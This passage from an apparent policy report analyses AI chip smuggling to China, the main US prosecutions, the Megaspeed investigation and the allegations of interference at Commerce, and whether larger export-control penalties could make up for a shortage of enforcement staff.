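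Other evidence also suggests that the trade is large. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the Financial Times found dealers had sold $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips in China in three months of 2025. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in just six months of government records and thought its count was almost certainly too low.

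*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that a single broker had helped move about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. That would raise the total towards the upper half of Epoch's range, but the claim comes from two people who know the broker, and some of the chips may already be in Epoch's list of cases.

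Epoch's list includes a large uncertain item, 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation by American officials. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them. Epoch had allowed for anything from none to all of the 50,000 reaching China, so its estimate does not depend entirely on whether Nvidia's later statement is correct.

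Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be fair on a global scale, but the controls are meant to limit China's share.

### The main criminal cases

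Federal prosecutors have announced at least six large AI chip cases since August 2025.

| Case | Charges announced | Alleged activity | Value ($ million) | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | 2022–2025 | about 40 | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 2023–2025 | about 4 | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | December 2025 | 2024–2025 | 160 | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two men pleaded not guilty |
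| Super Micro, New York | March 2026 | 2024–2025 | 2,500 | One man pleaded guilty, the company's co-founder denies the charges |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | – | about 170 | Three people charged |
| EarthMade, California | October 2026 | 2023–2024 | 300 | Owner arrested |

Some of the values are rough. The ALX figure assumes the company shipped about 1,600 H100s, as Epoch believes, at $25,000 each. The Florida figure is the money the defendants allegedly received from China.

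In the Operation Gatekeeper case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 and admitted to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The pleas came ten days after the end of fiscal year 2025, for which BIS listed no convictions for AI chip smuggling. The local US attorney called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026. The Wire China reported that two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026.

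Prosecutors announced the operation on the same day that President Trump said he would allow sales of some advanced chips to China. Many of the smuggled chips were the model he had just approved. The policy change does not excuse earlier illegal exports, but it may make a jury less likely to see the chips as a grave danger.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida case involving a front company, Janford Realtor, that had never done any real estate business. Its owners and two associates allegedly sent 400 older Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 newer H200 chips.

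On 19 March 2026 agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. A third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, was a fugitive at the time. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian buyer purchased $2.5 billion of servers at the men's direction. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

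On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment in the case (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, Department of Justice, 2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the new version adds the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems and alleges that Megaspeed was involved. Epoch had counted the Megaspeed and Super Micro chips separately, so it may have counted some of them twice.

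In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) says they sought millions of dollars' worth from a California hardware company. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* gives a figure of $170 million for what appears to be the same case.

In October, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent servers to China through third countries using false paperwork. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia over about ten months of 2024, according to Kovar.

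### Did BIS find these cases itself?

Prosecutors seldom reveal what first drew attention to a smuggler, perhaps to protect informants and methods. The clearest sign of BIS's own work is in the ALX case, where Morrison Foerster notes that the company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. Even there, it is unclear whether the check started the investigation or agents requested it because they already suspected the company.

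BIS also acted in the Super Micro case well before the arrests. Epoch AI mentions a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer and the indictment. But BIS acted too late to stop many of the servers from reaching China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025, and the Commerce Department's inspection came after the manufacturer's audit that August. By then, the Financial Times had published its investigation of the Chinese black market, which repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers. Journalists may have led BIS to the buyer, or BIS may already have been investigating it.

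In the Texas case, the authorities detained chips, and prosecutors accuse Yuan of directing discussions about a story that would persuade the authorities to release them. A suspicious package could have started the investigation, but agents could equally have detained the chips because they were already watching the group. The origins of the Florida and EarthMade cases are also unclear.

It is easier to establish which agencies investigated these cases. BIS's Dallas office investigated the Texas case with HSI and the FBI. In Florida, BIS worked with HSI and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the military. The FBI was BIS's main partner in the Super Micro case. Officials from the FBI, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS all commented on Lui's arrest, which the FBI official attributed to the FBI's investigation.

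BIS had at least one partner in each of these four cases. If partners supplied some of the first leads and many of the agents, the government can pursue more chip smuggling than would be expected from BIS's headcount, and the cases are poor evidence of what BIS can find by itself.

### Charges as a share of smuggling

Coverage is the share of violations that enforcement detects and acts on. One way to estimate it for AI chips is to divide the value of the chips involved in criminal charges by the total value of chips smuggled.

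At an average price of about $19,500 each, 660,000 H100-equivalents are worth about $13 billion. Several of the 2024 cases in Epoch's list had a price of about $25,000 per H100-equivalent. The price was about $18,000 per H100-equivalent for the Super Micro servers, about half of which contained newer and more efficient chips. The average weights these two prices by Epoch's estimates for 2024 and 2025.

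The charges come to about $3.0 billion, excluding the Zheng case, in which the defendants may never have obtained the chips they sought. This is a high estimate because it treats all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers as smuggled and includes attempted exports in the Texas case. A stricter count would include only the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China, and only the 1,776 H100s that apparently got through in the Hao Global case. Adding the other cases brings the stricter count to about $0.9 billion.

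| Epoch estimate of smuggling through 2025 | H100-equivalents | Value ($ billion) | Coverage, generous count | Coverage, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 5.7 | 53% | 16% |
| Median | 660,000 | 12.9 | 23% | 7% |
| High | 1.6 million | 31 | 10% | 3% |

The generous count is probably closer to the truth. The indictment says the buyer diverted most of its servers to China. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand, where the buyer was reportedly based, has only a few hundred. If half of the Super Micro servers reached China, coverage would be about 13 percent at Epoch's median estimate.

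A more serious problem is that the coverage figure of 23 percent is partly circular. Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and it chose a median of 25 percent, partly because detection rates are about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It then used this guess to estimate total smuggling from the known cases. Dividing the known cases by that total is bound to give something near the original guess.

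Epoch's dealer estimate avoids most of this problem because it comes from the Chinese market. At its median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, the generous coverage figure is 22 percent, almost the same as before, but the range is even wider, from 7 to 67 percent. The evidence therefore supports, with low confidence, a central figure of roughly a fifth to a quarter at most.

Nearly all of that coverage comes from one case, Super Micro. Without it, the charges cover only about 4 percent of Epoch's median estimate. Before the arrests in March 2026, the charges covered less than 2 percent. Because a single indictment changed coverage this much, coverage is a poor measure of how enforcement is improving from year to year.

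Coverage of the same period will also rise as more cases become public. The EarthMade scheme allegedly ended in 2024, but prosecutors did not charge Lui until September 2026, and the list Epoch published that April does not include the scheme. Other investigations of shipments in 2024 and 2025 are presumably still secret.

Foreign cases add a little to the share of smuggling that enforcement reaches. Singapore has charged three people over servers worth $390 million, which would raise the generous figure, based on Epoch's median, from 23 to 26 percent. BIS's administrative cases could add more, but its large recent settlements over China concerned chipmaking equipment and software, which these estimates don't cover.

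### How much did the cases stop?

Criminal charges often come after the chips have been shipped. In the Super Micro case, the servers worth $510 million had shipped about ten months before the arrests. In the Texas case, agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, at most about a third of the value of the chips at issue. In the Florida case, agents stopped the two later exports but not the first two.

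Seizures in these cases therefore seem to total little more than $50 million, or about 0.4 percent of the value that Epoch's median implies. This total excludes goods that BIS detained without a criminal case and shipments that its hold on the Super Micro buyer stopped. The hold alone may have prevented more smuggling than all the seizures, given how much the buyer had been ordering.

Arrests can also prevent future shipments by breaking up a network or deterring other smugglers. Epoch thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. But it assumes in its dealer model that there are dozens of sellers, and those still operating could take over the customers of anyone who is arrested. How quickly they take over probably depends on whether they can find another company able to place large orders without attracting suspicion.

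A charge also does not prove that the alleged smuggling happened. Only Sun, Hsu and Hao Global are known to have pleaded guilty, and the other defendants are presumed innocent. If a jury acquitted Liaw, Sun's plea would still support much of the government's account of the Super Micro servers, but the case would be weaker evidence that executives organised the scheme.

Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants within about two years of the first alleged purchases. This suggests that agents do not delay large cases once they have good evidence, although the slowest chip cases are not yet public. More smuggling probably escapes enforcement because nobody has noticed it or had time to examine it than because of such delays.

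Peters told Congress in February 2026 that violators exploit BIS's limited staff by diverting more goods through more complex networks. Smuggling did grow between 2024 and 2025, while Export Enforcement's budget stayed flat. But the government also restricted the H20 in April 2025, which increased demand for banned chips, and Nvidia was producing more powerful chips that were worth more on the black market. These changes would have encouraged smuggling even if BIS had employed more agents.

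### Officers in Southeast Asia

Most known smuggling routes pass through Southeast Asia, where BIS had only one or two export control officers in 2022 and 2023. Of its 11 officers, three were probably in Hong Kong and mainland China. The other eight covered seven posts, so Singapore could have had at most two.

One or two officers, each making the average of about 120 checks a year, would have made at most about 240. Those checks had to cover every kind of controlled product in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and their neighbours. A data centre with thousands of servers takes much longer to inspect than a small trading firm's office. Agents on temporary trips from the United States and officers from elsewhere could have helped, but they had other regions and cases to cover.

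The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. If smuggling explains most of it, one or two officers were facing thousands of diverted servers a year in Malaysia alone. A few companies can account for most of the chips, so the officers would not have needed to visit every buyer. But it was difficult to know which companies to visit and to get there before the servers left.

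BIS has since expanded its overseas staff, but it is unclear how many of the new posts are in Southeast Asia. If the region received its current share of the 25 posts in the 2026 budget, it would have two to four officers. BIS could reasonably send more because Southeast Asia is now prominent in chip cases. However, its officers there would also have to handle a new kind of violation.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

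For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014.

The rule BIS issued in November 2026 narrows this exception. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China or another country on a restricted list. Some businesses have 90 days to comply with parts of the rule.

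"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Many small customers fall below it, which should keep the number of cases manageable. A Chinese company training a leading AI model would need far more chips than that.

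In an investigation under this rule, unlike a smuggling case, officers need to know who rents the servers as well as whether they are in place. They may have to trace the customer's owners through several countries and compare contracts with usage records. A data centre can also switch customers within hours, so the results of a visit may soon be out of date. Few agents whose experience is in shipping fraud are likely to be experts in cloud computing.

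The rule also creates work before any investigation begins, because companies will apply for licences and the Office of Enforcement Analysis will have to research some of the foreign parties named in the applications. BIS was already monitoring a new category of legal trade. In January 2026 it began to consider licences to export some older AI chips, including the H200, to buyers in China, with conditions on security and on who may use the chips remotely. Morrison Foerster expects monitoring this trade to require more resources. The trade may also complicate smuggling cases, because an H200 found in China is no longer a clear sign of a violation.

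The rule could save enforcement staff some work. Previously, investigators who found a suspicious data centre operator had to prove that chips had physically gone to China. They can now bring a case over chips that stayed in Malaysia if the exporter knew about large Chinese customers. Licence applications will also give analysts information about data centres that BIS previously had to find itself.

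A rule that cut off much of China's remote access to AI chips could either increase or reduce smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, so such a rule would leave Chinese companies short of chips. Some would probably buy Chinese chips or apply for licences, and others would turn to smugglers. When the government restricted the H20 in 2025, the Financial Times found a thriving black market within three months. If something similar happens in 2027, BIS will have to investigate more smuggling while it is still learning how to police the data centres.

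## When chip investigations stall, is the cause too few staff or decisions by officials?

A staff shortage probably did not stall the best-known AI chip investigation. Agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were well into investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, when they reportedly stopped work in late 2025 and the Justice Department took over. Unnamed officials link the handover to contact between Nvidia's top lawyer and the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted properly.

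Former Commerce staff also allege that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his deputies held back dozens of other chip cases. Lutnick's office denies this. There is less public evidence for this wider claim, and overloaded staff could have caused some of the same delays.

The remedy depends on the cause. Congress can pay for more agents, but they will achieve little on chips if their superiors stop the cases. Replacing the superiors won't help if the main problem is that agents have more leads than they can read.

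### The inquiry up to June 2025

Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on hardware built with Nvidia technology from June 2024 to February 2026, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Agents suspected that some of the chips were reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (U.S. Department of Justice, 17 November 2026) gives the departments' account of the early inquiry. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, its agents asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and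 interviewed its chief executive.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that American authorities also asked for Megaspeed records in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Teter did not say which agency had asked.

BIS seems to have had enough staff to pursue this case. In at most 18 months, agents had asked the supplier for its records, inspected the company abroad and questioned the person who ran it. Few investigations can get that much attention in an office where each agent has more than 20 cases. According to the departments, BIS had also found the case itself.

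### Nvidia's contact with the agents

In 2025, Teter phoned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Weeks later, according to YAC News, someone at Commerce told the agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The agents also received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or on what authority.

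YAC News is a small campaigning outlet that drew heavily on larger newspapers for this story. It cautions that the order of events does not prove that the call led to the instruction or that the instruction changed any decision in the case.

In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents and said that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about Megaspeed. The New York Times reported this in November 2026, and Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes its article at length. Agents sometimes talk to companies' representatives during a case, but these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their superior. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the investigation.

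The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. He told them to keep handling the case by the book, according to a Commerce official cited in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026).

Commerce and Nvidia both reject the suggestion of interference. The Commerce official said Kessler never directed the agents to share information with Nvidia, and a BIS spokesman said the bureau does all its enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia accepts that Teter contacted the department, but said the purpose was to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal transshipment. Neither reply settles the agents' concern, which was whether Kessler had told the company it could approach them.

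### The pause and the handover

Later in 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and then took over the case, according to the officials who spoke to the Times. In their joint statement, the two departments confirmed that Justice had taken the lead after the June visit, but they gave no date and did not mention a pause or Nvidia's emails.

The official account is compatible with the Times report, since the lead could have changed several months after the visit. The departments said they wanted to address "inaccurate information" but did not identify which reports were wrong. In *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) took the statement to mean that the inquiry had never been interrupted, which goes further than the departments did.

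Singapore asked the United States for help with its own inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report listed in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a log of the allegations and replies. Three months earlier, officers from the two countries had visited Megaspeed together. BIS's staff numbers are unlikely to have changed enough over one summer to explain the drop in cooperation. But if prosecutors were already preparing a criminal case, they might have had legal reasons to withhold evidence.

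| Date | Event | Status | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Documented | – |
| May–June 2025 | BIS asks for Nvidia's records and visits Megaspeed | Documented | – |
| 2025 | Someone at Commerce tells agents to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler | Alleged | BIS says it works "strictly by the book" |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the agents and cites Kessler's permission | Alleged, though Nvidia confirms that Teter contacted Commerce | Commerce denies that Kessler told agents to share information |
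| September 2025 | Singapore asks for help and gets little | Alleged by Singapore | – |
| Late 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at Justice's request | Alleged | The departments mention no pause |
| After June 2025 | Justice takes the lead | Documented | – |
| 2024 onwards | Megaspeed takes part in diverting chips to China | Alleged | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |

### Why did the agents stop?

The officials who spoke to the Times said the government moved the case to protect it from accusations of undue influence. If they are right, Nvidia's email led to the pause, even if nobody at Commerce meant to help Megaspeed. Some of the officials said Kessler might have caused the problem inadvertently.

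Suspicions of espionage could have been another reason. American officials believe that a former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence, according to Stanciuc. Beijing rejects the claim, and as of mid-November 2026 the Justice Department had not determined whether it was true, according to another Taiwanese report, 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026). Unnamed sources say the suspicion existed by October 2025, shortly before the reported halt. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, investigates foreign spies, so it would have had good reason to want control of the case.

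The handover may also have been partly routine, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. But that explains a change of lead better than it explains a pause. In the Super Micro case, BIS agents helped lead the investigation up to the indictment.

All three reasons involve someone's decision rather than a lack of agents, but they differ in who made the decision and whether it was proper. The available evidence points more towards an order from the Justice Department to protect a prosecution than an order by a Commerce official to protect a company.

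The criminal investigation also continued after the handover. In the new Super Micro indictment of 8 December 2026, prosecutors accuse Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, of buying Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and other customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed is not a defendant. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the Department of Justice announcement that his department had been investigating for over a year, in coordination with Commerce and the FBI.

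About a year from handover to charges is not slow for an export case. The charges came a month after the first press reports about the pause. Prosecutors may have hurried because of the publicity, or they could equally have been planning the charges long before November.

### The decision not to list Megaspeed

BIS could have added Megaspeed to the Entity List without waiting for a prosecution. According to 黃, it had not done so by 17 November 2026, 17 months after agents visited the company.

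Workload is a poor explanation for this. A listing takes far less staff time than a criminal case, and agents had already gathered much of the evidence. BIS added 142 other parties to the list in fiscal 2025. Treasury had also pushed to list Megaspeed, and when the subject came up on 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen", Public Trust Tracker reports. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

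On 16 November, President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". Trump was defending Lutnick, and the remark is too vague to confirm who delayed what, or why.

The delay could have a legitimate reason. Prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to hold off so that suspects keep trading and leave evidence. That argument is weaker here because Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that it was under investigation. Commerce may also have thought a listing was less urgent once Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. But the trade records cover the period up to February 2026, eight months after Nvidia's decision. If Megaspeed was still buying then, perhaps from resellers, a listing would have restricted those sales.

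### What former Commerce staff allege

Megaspeed is one case. CBS News has published accounts from Commerce insiders who describe a much wider problem.

CBS News published *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* on 16 November 2026. In it, former officials described Lutnick's tenure as marked by "chaos" and "micromanaging", and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

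The second, on 3 December, was CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators were so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official told CBS, and said staff "were not empowered" to enforce the law fully.

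That official was complaining about a lack of authority rather than a lack of colleagues. People who worked there would have known about both problems, so their emphasis on authority deserves some weight. But they are unnamed, and some may have left on bad terms. An agent can also know that a superior failed to approve a step but not know why. It is unclear how many people CBS relied on, or whether some of them also spoke to the Times.

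Retellings have made the claim stronger. Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Lutnick allegedly tried to halt the investigations, while CBS's headline says only that he and his deputies "impeded" them. An official could impede a case without wanting to end it, for example by insisting on approving every step.

Besides denying interference, the departments said in the joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under President Trump. These are probably the six cases described earlier, which involve 16 people and one company. They show that the administration did not block every case about Nvidia chips. But a count of prosecutions would leave out any case that ended inside Commerce, and the FBI or another agency outside Commerce worked on at least four of the six. The departments'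 figures are therefore compatible with the CBS account.

### Comparing the two explanations

Some of the evidence fits only one explanation, but a good deal of it fits both.

| Question | If staff are too few | If officials hold cases back | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does BIS open chip cases? | It opens few, or opens them and neglects them | It opens many, which then stop | CBS reports dozens of cases |
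| How does the work stop? | Gradually | Abruptly, after an order | Megaspeed reportedly stopped abruptly |
| Which subjects suffer? | All of them | Mainly chips, or one company | Total indictments rose, with no figures by subject |
| Does BIS take steps that need little staff time? | Yes | No | BIS had not listed Megaspeed by mid-November 2026 |
| What happens when the FBI takes a case? | It speeds up because the FBI has more agents | It speeds up because Commerce officials no longer control it | Prosecutors have brought charges, which fits both |
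| When did the delays begin? | Before 2025 | In 2025 | Staff reported overload before 2025, and the alleged halt came in 2025 |

If the CBS report is right, BIS agents had opened dozens of chip cases, so the bureau was not too busy to open any. Short staffing could still explain why cases stalled, because a neglected case can look much like a blocked one. With 26 cases each, agents have about 69 hours a year for the average case, and one that needs records from Malaysia could easily go months without progress.

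BIS could probably have found enough agents to spend 225 hours a year on each of these cases, about what an FBI agent with eight cases could manage. If "dozens" means 24 to 96 cases, that would take 3 to 12 full-time agents, and BIS has about 150 and calls advanced chips a priority. Large smuggling rings take more time to investigate. If each case needed 900 hours a year, the same cases would take 12 to 48 agents, and the upper figure is almost a third of the workforce. A shortage of agents could therefore explain why many chip cases moved slowly, but it is a less convincing explanation for why nearly all of them stopped.

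The bureau's totals provide little evidence either way. Indictments rose by almost half in fiscal 2025, so enforcement as a whole does not seem to have collapsed while chip cases stalled, which fits interference somewhat better than a staff shortage. But many of those indictments came from work in earlier years, and a few dozen stalled cases would be at most about 3 percent of the roughly 3,450 that agents had open, so BIS could have lost all of them without a visible effect on its yearly figures.

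The timing also fits both explanations. Lutnick and Kessler took office in 2025, the same year that BIS was losing experienced people and HSI agents were moving to immigration work.

It is also hard to tell whether officials favoured Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that smugglers want. Almost any AI chip case involves its products, so slow progress on chip cases in general would look the same as special treatment for the company. The most specific evidence of different treatment is the reported instruction to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler, because a staff shortage would not explain it. But a manager might want a single point of contact with a company that also has licence applications before the bureau.

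BIS fined Applied Materials the legal maximum in February 2026, so it was not lenient towards big companies generally. But Applied Materials had broken the rules itself, whereas in most smuggling cases someone else diverted products that Nvidia had made.

Both explanations can also be true at once. If agents need a political appointee's approval to contact the main supplier, every chip case has to wait for that one person. More agents would open more cases and lengthen the wait. A heavy caseload also makes interference harder to notice, because an agent who has to stop working on one case has 25 others to work on.

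Much of the testimony for the staffing explanation comes from Kessler, who has an interest in the matter because some of the press allegations concern his own conduct. In July 2026, about eight months after the reported pause, he told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle. The allegations came later, so he was not answering them. Officials in the previous administration had also asked for more agents, which gives his claim some support. But it would be unwise to rely on his account alone to decide why chip cases stalled.

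### Demands from Congress

Senator Elizabeth Warren began demanding enforcement records before the Megaspeed story broke. On 23 July 2026 she wrote to Kessler requesting documents under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026). The act requires Commerce to hand over information obtained under the export rules if the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee asks for it. As the committee's senior Democrat, Warren could make the request without Republican support.

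Her letter was about another way that officials' decisions can prevent cases. The Chinese company Huawei had used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that required chip factories to presume that such chips need an export licence unless the factory has made certain checks on the customer. That rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for these chips worldwide. The Trump administration then announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.

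Warren argued that this had removed the licence requirement that the factory rule depended on, and that TSMC could again make advanced chips for unvetted buyers. Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, and she wanted him to do so. If she is right about the loophole, some shipments that would once have led to an investigation no longer will, however many agents BIS hires. The number of cases would fall, but the statistics would not show that the administration's choice was the reason.

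Congress took up Megaspeed in November. On 4 November the Republican chairs of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a closed briefing. Later that month the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Outlook India (2026) reports that one of their questions is whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce influenced the Megaspeed inquiry.

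Blanche has denied that the Justice Department is investigating Lutnick over the export controls, EconoTimes reports. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Until then, the public evidence about who stopped which cases will be mostly statements by unnamed staff and short replies from spokespeople.

Lawmakers could learn more from case records than from further testimony. BIS's case system should show when agents last worked on each case, so lawmakers could compare chip cases with other China cases before and after early 2025. Suppose the typical gap between recorded actions rose from 60 days to 150 in chip cases, but only from 60 to 80 in the others. A general staff shortage would account for about 20 of the extra 90 days, and something specific to chips would have to explain the other 70. If both groups had slowed by about 90 days, the staffing explanation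 would look much stronger.

Investigators could also pull the closing records for every chip case that BIS closed without action in 2025, check which reason staff gave, and ask the agent whether it was the real one. For open but idle cases, they could check whether a request to contact Nvidia or issue a subpoena was waiting for a superior's approval.

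## Can larger penalties make up for few investigators?

Larger penalties can make up for part of the shortage of investigators when the offender is a company with money and a business to protect in the United States. They do much less against shell companies and brokers abroad, who play a large part in the alleged chip smuggling. Congress considered a higher civil maximum in 2026 but does not seem to have passed it by early December.

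### Becker's argument

The economist Gary Becker made the case for heavier penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is $1 million for both a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine and a 20 percent chance of a $5 million fine.

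Raising fines costs the government much less than catching more offenders. BIS might need hundreds more agents to double the chance of catching offenders, while Congress can double the maximum fine by amending a law. A government that wants to save money should therefore catch fewer offenders and fine them more heavily, as long as they can pay.

Becker also discussed the main objection to this, which is that people with experience of the courts generally thought offenders cared more about the chance of conviction than about the size of the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached a similar conclusion in a 2013 review of deterrence research. Most of that research is about street crime and prison, so it may not apply to a company with a legal department. But companies may also discount a heavy fine, because the executives who approve an illegal sale may earn a bonus that year and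 leave long before the company pays.

Larger fines also do not deter companies that do not know they need a licence. This matters more now because government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

### The legal maximums

In February 2026 Peters told Congress that the maximum civil penalty was the higher of twice the transaction's value and about $374,000. The exact figure for 2025 was $374,474 per violation, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025* (2025). BIS fined Hallewell Ventures that amount for sending a business jet from the Maldives to Russia without a licence.

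Peters contrasted this with the arms export rules, which he said allow about $1.2 million per violation, and argued that BIS's penalties were too low to deter violations. The difference matters for small transactions but much less for AI chips, because twice the value of any sale above $600,000 is already more than $1.2 million. For the $7.6 million order of 27 servers described earlier, the civil maximum would be about $15 million.

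The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Another federal law lets courts fine offenders twice their gain, which can far exceed $1 million. Cadence's criminal fine was $78.5 million for one count of conspiracy.

In October 2025 two Republican congressmen, Keith Self and Michael McCaul, introduced *H.R. 5853* (2025), a bill to raise the maximum civil penalty. It would increase the fixed limit to $1.2 million and the other limit from twice to four times the value of the sale, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The fourfold limit matters more for AI servers because it exceeds the fixed limit for any sale above $300,000, which is little more than the price of one server.

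The bill has support from both parties. It passed its House committee 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Senator John Kennedy introduced a Senate version in June, but a bill tracker, wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026), lists no action since its referral to the Banking Committee. The penalty increase is not among the three export control bills that the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names in the House's final version of the annual defence bill.

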